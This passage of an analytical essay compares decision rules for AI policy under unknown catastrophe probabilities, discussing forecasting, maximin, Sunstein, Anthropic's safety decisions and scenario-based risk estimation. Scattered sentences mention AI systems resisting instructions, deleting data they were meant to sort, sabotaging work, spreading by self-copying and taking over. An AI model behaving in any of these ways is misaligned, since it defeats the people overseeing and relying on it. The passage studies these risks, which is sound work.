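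The argument is most open to dispute at this point. A rule about who must justify a policy can determine what a government may do, but not how large the risk is. Even if extinction forecasts are unreliable, the risk could still be large.

The rule also depends on what counts as the default. Price puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss the risk. Regulators of medicines usually require the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe, even though this restricts what the manufacturer can sell. Similarly, a company building dangerous AI arguably owes a justification to the people it puts at risk without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a drug company can run trials, while nobody knows what would prove an AI system safe. Even so, the liberal principle alone doesn't settle which side must justify its position first.

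Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast of their own about existential risk. They write of restrictions on AI development that "not only are such policies unnecessary, they are likely to increase x-risk". A reader of the essay replied that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. This seems right, unless there is separate evidence about what restrictions do, which Narayanan and Kapoor later tried to provide.

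Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth and are sure that engineers will deflect it. The probability of disaster is then close to zero, but that would be a foolish reason to cancel the deflection. A government needs to know the risk with and without a policy. "Doing nothing" has a clear meaning for an asteroid, but its meaning for AI safety is unclear because AI companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary development. Many published estimates of AI risk don't say which safety measures they assume.

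### Hickman's defence of forecasts

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that numbers make such claims clearer.

In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 percent. Attackers then use AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate to one in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 percent. The size of each change shows how likely each person had thought the attack was.

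However, the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate of the whole risk. The error rather supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also describes Metaculus forecasts of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Users gave it a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This example makes forecasting look good, but the question was settled within three months, and forecasters could follow news of Russian troops gathering at the border.

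Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, makes a more modest case in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks policy debates need a reference set of probabilities so people can see where they disagree. He compares this with surveys of professional forecasters, which have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Inflation forecasts can be checked against each year's figures, but extinction forecasts would have to be useful without such a check. They can still show, for example, that two people disagree about whether anyone could control advanced AI rather than about when it will arrive.

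Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, since they object only to governments using the numbers to justify policy. They also favour forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs. Hickman's questions about their own position are harder to answer. If restrictions would increase existential risk, how large would the increase be? And if governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates, what should that range be?

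### Policies for more than one future

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fuller answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it. Since they don't expect experts to agree, they want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies are wrong.

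They call this approach resilience and divide its policies into four groups. Three contain measures they expect to help whatever happens, such as protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth includes open model releases and more competition between AI companies. They think these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing them, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

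The first three groups largely answer the objection that uncertainty cuts both ways, because a government can adopt them without agreeing on a probability. The fourth does not. Suppose that an open release brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays controllable and a loss of 200 if it doesn't. If *s* is the chance that it doesn't, the release is worthwhile by expected value only when

(1 − *s*) × 1 > *s* × 200, or *s* < 0.5%

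With these invented figures, someone who put *s* at 0.12 percent would allow the release and someone who put it at 20 percent would not. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of cost-benefit analysis, partly because nobody knows the costs and benefits either. Yet by recommending the release, they judge the bad case unlikely enough to accept.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

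This label covers both the 2 percent for YR4, which came from measurements and well-tested physics, and the estimates for AI, which have no such basis. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay's claim that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. If research can now resolve the question, Friedman and Zeckhauser's third kind of confidence favours doing that research first, provided that dangerous AI doesn't arrive in the meantime.

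AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the distinction altogether. It points out that the probability of nuclear war is also disputed: a quarter of forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. Like Alexander's answer to Cowen, it cites the early response to COVID-19 as a warning, and it accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of much the same fallacy. The accusation is unfair to their policies, which include research, monitoring and stronger defences, but it is fairer as a warning to officials who might hear a risk called "speculative" and do nothing.

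Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from the gradual spread of AI's effects. Calling AI normal means putting it in a reference class with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they assume AI is similar enough for established patterns to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This may be a good assumption for predicting how quickly offices will adopt AI, but it is less well supported for predicting whether people can control a superintelligence. In 2024, they had said that no reference class was suitable for that question.

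### From doubtful forecasts to costly restrictions

Their position in 2026 relies more on the downsides of restrictions than on the weakness of the forecasts. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May, responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't yet happened, limits people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. They now say explicitly that precaution is sometimes warranted, and they regard testing models before release and limiting chip exports as fairly mild measures.

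Most of the essay is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting the best models gains only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. To gain more time, a government would have to license or ban open models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. They would rather use the time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

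This is a better argument against restrictions than the unreliability of extinction forecasts, because people can check how far open models lag behind and whether the defences work. It applies less well to an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, including its developer's. Screening DNA orders would block one route such an AI might take, but a few months' delay could be more useful if the developer needed that time to find out whether its system was safe.

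Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that American governments have done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They want governments to get better at this ordinary work. An official who doubts that governments will improve in time has to weigh restrictions against weak defences instead of good ones, and the result depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

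## The worst-case rule: Sunstein on regulating AI when probabilities are unknown

An official may have to choose an AI policy before anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is. Some legal scholars think the official should then choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. The worst outcome people describe for advanced AI is extinction, so the rule seems to favour restricting AI however weak the forecasts are.

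Supporters of this argument need not think a catastrophe is likely. They treat not knowing its probability as a reason for caution, whereas Cowen started from the same ignorance and concluded that society should go ahead.

### Ellsberg's urns

Most people dislike betting on unknown odds. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. The other holds 100 balls, each red or blue, in unknown proportions. A player is told which colour wins a prize, then chooses an urn to draw from. Farber (2022) reports in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that most people choose the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins.

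No single probability can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think the other urn has fewer than 50 red balls. It would then have more than 50 blue balls, so they should prefer it when betting on blue. But they choose the known urn again, which breaks Savage's rules for consistent choice.

Farber thinks this may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know exactly what the urns can contain, but is often sensible elsewhere. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably don't understand the situation, and neither model may be right. For example, the urn might also contain green balls, or the organiser might refuse to pay. A regulator with one reassuring and one alarming model of AI has the same reason to be wary.

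A dislike of unknown odds can be a reason to choose a cautious policy, but it reveals nothing about what is in the urn.

### One choice under several rules

Suppose a government can either restrict a new AI system or let it proceed. Restricting it pays 1 whatever happens. Proceeding pays 10 if all goes well and −100 in a catastrophe. The payoffs are invented. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of proceeding is

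(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−100) = 10 − 110*p*

This equals 1 when *p* is 9/110, or about 8.2 percent. By expected value, the government should proceed if the probability is lower than that and restrict if it is higher.

Under maximin, the government should restrict, because the worst payoff from restricting is 1 and the worst from proceeding is −100. The choice doesn't depend on *p*, so it would be the same even if everyone knew that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion.

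In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme version, in which the decision maker starts with a set of plausible probabilities, calculates each option's expected value using the probability that is worst for that option, and chooses the option with the highest result. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent, proceeding is worth at least 4.5, so the government should proceed. If the range extends to 20 percent, proceeding could be worth as little as −12, so it should restrict. This version also explains people's choices between Ellsberg's urns. Someone who thinks the unknown urn has between 30 and 70 red balls will bet on red as if there were 30 red balls, and on blue as if there were 30 blue ones.

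The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the probability is between 1 and 20 percent, proceeding is worth 8.9 at best and −12 at worst. An official who gives the worst case a weight of one quarter gets

(0.25 × −12) + (0.75 × 8.9) ≈ 3.7

and proceeds. An official who gave it a weight above about 38 percent would restrict.

Savage proposed minimising the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what you get and what the best choice would have given you. Restricting an AI that would have gone well loses 9, and proceeding into a catastrophe loses 101, so by this rule the government should restrict. If the government has a range of probabilities for catastrophe, it can compare expected values instead. With a range of 1 to 12 percent, restricting could be worse than proceeding by up to 7.9, but proceeding could be worse than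 restricting by at most 4.2, so the government should proceed.

| Plausible chance of catastrophe | Gilboa and Schmeidler | Hurwicz, with a quarter weight on the worst case | Savage's regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| 1–12% | Restrict | Proceed | Proceed |
| 1–20% | Restrict | Proceed | Restrict |
| 10–20% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0–100% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

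The choice among the three rules can matter only if the range includes probabilities both below and above 8.2 percent. Otherwise, all three agree with expected value. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected estimates on both sides of that figure, 0.12 percent from sceptics and 20 percent from worried experts.

But the 8.2 percent threshold depends on the payoffs. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.9 percent. Two officials who seem to disagree about how to handle uncertainty may disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how much good AI would do.

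### When restriction could also end badly

The example assumes that restriction is perfectly safe, but it might deprive the world of a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic, or let a less careful country take the lead in AI. Suppose that restricting usually yields 1 but yields −100 if such a disaster follows. Both policies then have a worst case of −100, so maximin ranks them equally. If the disaster after restriction were −101 instead, proceeding would be the maximin choice, even if that disaster had a one-in-a-million chance and the AI catastrophe a one-in-five chance.

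Gilboa and Schmeidler's version works better because it takes account of probabilities. If restriction leads to disaster with probability *q*, it is worth 1 − 101*q*. Suppose *q* is at most 5 percent and the probability of an AI catastrophe is at most 20 percent. At worst, restriction is then worth about −4 and proceeding is worth −12, so the government should still restrict. If *q* could be as high as 15 percent, restriction is worth about −14 at worst, and the government should proceed.

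If only AI could cause extinction, which is worse than any pandemic or loss of leadership, then maximin favours restriction, but only if restriction rules out extinction by AI. If another country could build the same system, extinction is possible under either policy. That is why Cowen thought holding back would be no safer.

### When Sunstein would use the rule

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the worst-case rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. He allowed a few exceptions, including Knightian uncertainty, and has since examined that one further, with AI as one of his examples.

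Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which nobody can narrow down the probability at all, from bounded uncertainty, in which people can give a range but can't say which probabilities within it are more likely. A range of 1.99 to 2 percent is almost an ordinary risk, while a range of 1 to 99 percent is close to pure uncertainty.

If the range of possible outcomes is narrow enough, a regulator can use what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Likewise, banning a use of AI would be a mistake if that use costs society $500 million but brings at least $600 million in benefits. The method does not work when the possible harms range from nothing to extinction.

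For those cases, Sunstein turns to the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. Rawls thought the rule made most sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, applied these conditions to the environment. He imagines choosing between an option where you either win $100 or get shot and one where you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any technology by inventing a disaster it might cause.

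This requirement involves a judgement about probability, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability isn't negligible. Someone who claims to know nothing about the probability of an AI catastrophe can't make that judgement, so they can't use maximin on Gardiner's terms. But showing that a threat is realistic is easier than estimating its probability. For example, evidence that AI systems sometimes resist instructions makes loss of control more credible, but it isn't enough to determine whether the probability is 2 percent or 20 percent.

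AI only partly fits Rawls's conditions. Reliable probabilities are missing and extinction is unacceptable, but people care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine and living standards. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains. Similarly, he disagrees with Gardiner about climate change because he thinks doing everything possible to prevent the worst would raise energy prices enough to cause real poverty.

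### Objections to maximin

One objection is that the rule is trivial when Rawls's conditions hold, since of course people should avoid a catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein largely accepts this. He thinks the hard question is whether to follow maximin when it means giving up a lot.

Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option gives a 99.9999 percent chance of a wonderful life and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible one. Another gives a 60 percent chance of a very bad life and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example supplies the probabilities that people lack under Knightian uncertainty. He admits that the objection holds if people know that the probability of disaster is tiny, for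 instance between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this problem. In the AI example, proceeding would be worth at least 9.9 at any probability in that range, so the government would proceed.

The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage in rejecting Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, an official who restricts AI in the example acts as though the chance of catastrophe were above 8.2 percent, but that choice isn't evidence that the chance is that high.

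The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a rough range, such as 1 to 5 percent. He accepts this but thinks there are exceptions, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. But even those four numbers would make a useful range. They are all above 8.2 percent, so someone who was sure that one of them was right would restrict AI in the example under any of the rules.

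Sunstein favors a more moderate approach than maximin. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a value of 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another has a value of 15 at best and −6 at worst. A regulator following maximin would choose the first. But if the difference between −5 and −6 is small, the chance of an extra 5 may well be worth it. If −6 means that someone dies and −5 doesn't, the cautious choice looks much better.

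Sunstein also warns that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left for a merely very bad event with a 90 percent chance of happening. Still, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the catastrophe is genuine and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He is prepared to accept that we may take too many precautions as a result.

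The worst-case rule is good advice about safeguards that sacrifice little. It doesn't settle whether to ban advanced AI, because the worst case is extinction but the losses from a ban could also be enormous. Sunstein says no simple rule works in the hardest cases and someone has to make a judgement.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that if people suspect a technology or other action could cause total, irreversible ruin, society should forbid it, whatever its benefits, until its supporters show with near certainty that it is safe. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

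One of their reasons is that small risks accumulate. A one in 10,000 chance of extinction may seem acceptable once, but after 10,000 such risks the chance that at least one has ended in extinction is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each new AI system carried the same one in 10,000 risk of causing extinction, the chance of extinction after 50,000 systems would be over 99 percent. If people learned enough from each system to halve the risk from the next, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000. Anyone who accepts a small risk of extinction as a one-off should therefore explain why there won't be many more like it, or why later ones will be smaller.

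Taleb and colleagues also treat extinction as an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Any probability of extinction above zero then makes the expected loss infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. This is Pascal's wager with the sign reversed, and it has a similar weakness. If humanity could also go extinct under a ban on AI, say in a pandemic, the ban has an infinite expected loss too, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer it.

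They argue more convincingly that people who distrust scientific models should often be more cautious. Suppose a model predicts that a technology will bring a benefit of 5, with a standard deviation of 10, and that ruin begins at −25. If the possible results follow a bell curve, the chance of ruin is 0.13 percent. Doubling the standard deviation makes it about 50 times higher, at 6.7 percent. But if the model had predicted a result of −35, well into ruin, doubling the standard deviation would lower the chance of ruin from 84 to 69 percent. As with the collider reports, doubt about a model makes a very small or very large estimate less extreme.

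It isn't obvious which technologies belong in the forbidden category. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, because altered genes can spread around the world, but would accept small amounts of nuclear power, because its accidents stay local. The political theorist Jon Elster had earlier used maximin to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. An AI that could copy itself from computer to computer could spread, but to show that it could cause ruin, someone would also have to explain what it could do once it had spread.

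### The same uncertainty, opposite policies

The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. He points out that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. He argues that precaution is justified when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and that AI carries such a risk. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. He also mentions an AI system that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted it instead, and the many species that humans have wiped out.

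If officials can rely on the experts' estimate of 10 percent, they don't need maximin, because in the example expected value already favours restriction at that probability. Otherwise, they need other evidence that the risk is more than trivial. Tokson's examples of AI systems misbehaving provide some, though deleting a file, for example, is far less serious than causing extinction.

Tokson also accepts that a government might reasonably decide against regulation if it thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. A strict follower of maximin couldn't accept that. He recommended a modest law, California's SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it two weeks later. Such a law is easier to defend by comparing its fairly low cost with the harm it might prevent than by appealing to maximin.

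Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, starts from the same uncertainty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that generative AI is too changeable, and the societies that use it too complex, for anyone to know the harms in advance. On this view, rules that require companies to identify and manage risks beforehand depend on knowledge that nobody has. Howell considers some harm inevitable while people learn, and prefers rules for particular uses, along with insurance or other ways to compensate people afterwards.

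This could work well for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, because the company can repay the customer, but nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction. Howell is right that risk management can't prevent harms no one has thought of, but it can prevent some of the harms people have described. Howell and Tokson mainly disagree about whether the harm might be irreversible and how much early rules would hold back innovation. Both are uncertain about the probabilities, but that uncertainty doesn't settle either question.

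### Farber's questions and a search for better options

Farber's proposal is for American government agencies, which often have to analyse the costs and benefits of a new regulation. When he wrote in 2022, their official guidance was almost twenty years old. It advised agencies that couldn't estimate probabilities to describe several scenarios, but gave little help in choosing or using them.

Farber likes Hurwicz's method because an official has to answer only three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? How much weight should each get? In one of his examples, two models predict harms of $1 billion and $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. An official who gives the worse model a weight of 70 percent would count the harm as

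(0.7 × $10 billion) + (0.3 × $1 billion) = $7.3 billion

and would support a regulation costing $5 billion that prevents it. An official who gave the worse model 40 percent would count $4.6 billion and oppose the regulation. Everyone could see that the two officials disagree because one is more pessimistic, and voters could decide which of them they prefer.

The answer also depends heavily on which scenarios count as plausible. If someone adds a model that predicts $1 trillion of harm, even the more optimistic official would use a figure of about $400 billion. Farber's method makes the choice of models visible but doesn't determine whether the agency should include the new one. He would therefore require agencies to explain such choices, much as they already do when discussing uncertainty in environmental impact statements.

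Farber also describes robust decision making, a method from RAND. Analysts use a computer to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions about the future. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign it to cope with them, and test it again. They hope to find a policy that does reasonably well in most of these futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

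Redesigning a policy sometimes ends an argument about probabilities. Suppose the government in the AI example could release the system in stages and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. This would be worth 7 if all goes well and −20 in a catastrophe, for an expected value of 7 − 27*p*. If *p* is between 1 and 20 percent, the staged release is worth between 6.7 and 1.6, so it is always better than restriction. Full release is better than staged release only if *p* is below 3.6 percent. Someone who can't narrow the range has a good reason to choose the staged release. This works only if people could withdraw the system in time. The computer can also test only the futures that somebody has described.

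### Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic had to decide how to release its model Claude Opus 4 without knowing how dangerous it was. Under the company's safety policy, a model needed stricter safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required these safeguards if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold.

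Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

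Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 included filters that scan users' messages and the model's replies, and block a narrow range of dangerous information about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, they also included more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other attackers from stealing the model. The company expected the filters to block some harmless requests and moderately increase its computing costs. It said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

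Anthropic explained the decision by comparing its models' abilities, but gave no probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold or that anyone would use it in an attack. The phrase "could not rule out" described the limits of the company's tests and did not mean that the model was probably dangerous or that an attack was likely.

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, would have meant not releasing Opus 4 at all, because an attacker might get past even the filters. Anthropic instead took precautions that made the worst case less likely, while giving up fairly little and keeping most of the benefits of the release. This is close to what Sunstein recommends. The company didn't need a precise probability to justify it. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, to use invented figures, they would be worthwhile if they lowered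 the yearly probability of an attack by at least one in 20,000.

Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define that level by the time it reached this one, but had not publicly done so. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim without knowing exactly what the company has ruled out.

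The safeguards were also less complete than they seemed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. A 2025 risk estimate that assumed the filters were always running would have been too low, which is the kind of mistake Ord and colleagues warned about.

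### How Anthropic decides in 2026

As its models improved, Anthropic found it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold, for doing AI research, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that such judgements were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, the company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

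Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy, which had committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the argument that restriction also has a bad worst case. It may be correct, but every competing developer can make it.

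Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much the same risks, the company's board and an independent trust must also approve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

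In the August 2026 report, according to Benzinga, Anthropic treats its models as having crossed the weapons threshold that it could not rule out for Opus 4. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was less certain than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts several of those arguments and says he would want a "low" rating even if they convinced him.

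The change makes sense, but readers can't tell from a single word whether the danger has grown or Anthropic has become less sure of its methods. They need to know which, because better tests might bring the rating back down if the problem is uncertainty about the methods, but not if the danger has grown.

A higher weapons threshold applies to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, most of the case that Mythos 5.1 falls below the threshold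 rests on sessions in which people worked with the model and found that it lacked expert judgement and ideas.

Under the July policy, a model that crosses the higher threshold needs safeguards on a wider range of uses. Anthropic could add them early, as it did with Opus 4, but they might block more legitimate scientific work. The company would have to decide how much of that work to obstruct because of a danger it could not rule out.

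## Harms that nobody has described: a proposal to borrow from terrorism insurance

Anthropic designed its filters for a danger people had already described, the use of AI to make biological weapons. AI might also do harm in ways nobody has thought of. People often call such surprises "black swans", a term Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised in a 2007 book. Taleb defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have predicted it.

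An AI takeover doesn't fit this definition. Robots exterminate humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play R.U.R., and Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Carlsmith has since described one route in six steps. Calling a takeover a black swan wrongly suggests that nobody has imagined it. It also suggests that a takeover is very rare, which wouldn't follow even if nobody had imagined one.

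Whether people have imagined an event is no guide to how probable it is, because the answer depends on which people you consider. Europeans used "black swan" to mean something impossible until Dutch sailors saw black swans in Australia in 1697. The people who already lived there had always known about the birds, which didn't become any more common when the Dutch arrived.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

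Under Knightian uncertainty, people can at least list what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) deals with harms missing from that list, a situation it calls "radical uncertainty". The term comes from a book by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who also apply it to vague or badly defined problems.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has described but nobody has observed, and those that nobody has observed or thought of. An event can leave the last group when somebody thinks of it or it happens. They assume that it never returns to that group, because people keep records.

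Analysts who look only at past catastrophes treat the worst one on record as the worst that can happen. Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. Suppose a town has 99 years of river records and builds its flood wall to the height of the worst flood. Even if the climate never changes, there is a 50 percent chance of a higher flood in the next 99 years, because the highest flood of the 198 years is equally likely to fall in either half. The worst case is even harder to estimate for a new technology, because there are hardly any records.

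### The bomb in Atlanta

The American government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, and since 2017 the Treasury has required many insurers to estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

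The three groups of insurers in the exercise, which left out small insurers, expected to pay about $10.1 billion in claims, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). The government would cover $4.5 billion of this and later recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The Treasury sets a new scenario every year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

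The $10.1 billion is the estimated loss if the bomb goes off. The insurers didn't estimate how likely that was, although an insurer would need to know that to set a premium. Estimating the loss was easier, and it helped that insurers know what their customers' buildings are worth and can buy computer models of terrorist attacks.

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend the exercise to AI and include the harder half, estimating probability. A team would write a detailed story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would add the results to its running estimate of the total risk, publish them and commission another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist makes a nerve agent using an AI that designs toxic molecules, then leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars.

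### Adding up losses that haven't happened

Their model describes catastrophes as sudden jumps in a running total of losses. Catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and one doesn't make another more likely. If λ is the average number of catastrophes of one kind each year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The model also includes small everyday losses, which the exercise ignores.

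Expected losses from different kinds of catastrophe simply add up:

total = observed + imagined + unimagined

The sum of the first two is what Carpenter and colleagues call the "process-knowable risk estimate". Here is an example with invented figures.

| Catastrophe | Has it happened? | Average frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes | Once in 2 years | $400 million | $200 million |
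| Long regional power cut caused by AI | No, but described | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | No, but described | Once in 1,000 years | $500 billion | $500 million |

The estimate is $900 million a year. Now take an analyst who doesn't run the exercise but picks up a fraction π of the imagined risk from general reading. Carpenter and colleagues prove that this analyst's estimate differs from theirs by (π − 1) × λ × ξ, added up over the imagined catastrophes. If π is 0.3, that is

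(0.3 − 1) × $700 million = −$490 million

so the analyst expects losses of only $410 million a year.

They also prove that the analyst underestimates how much losses vary. If every catastrophe costs exactly its average, the variance of a year's losses is λ × ξ², summed over the kinds of catastrophe. The standard deviation is then $15.9 billion with the exercise and $8.7 billion without it, which matters to an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve. They also show that the exercise helps most in its early rounds if the analyst would eventually have learned about the missing dangers anyway.

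### Is the larger estimate more accurate?

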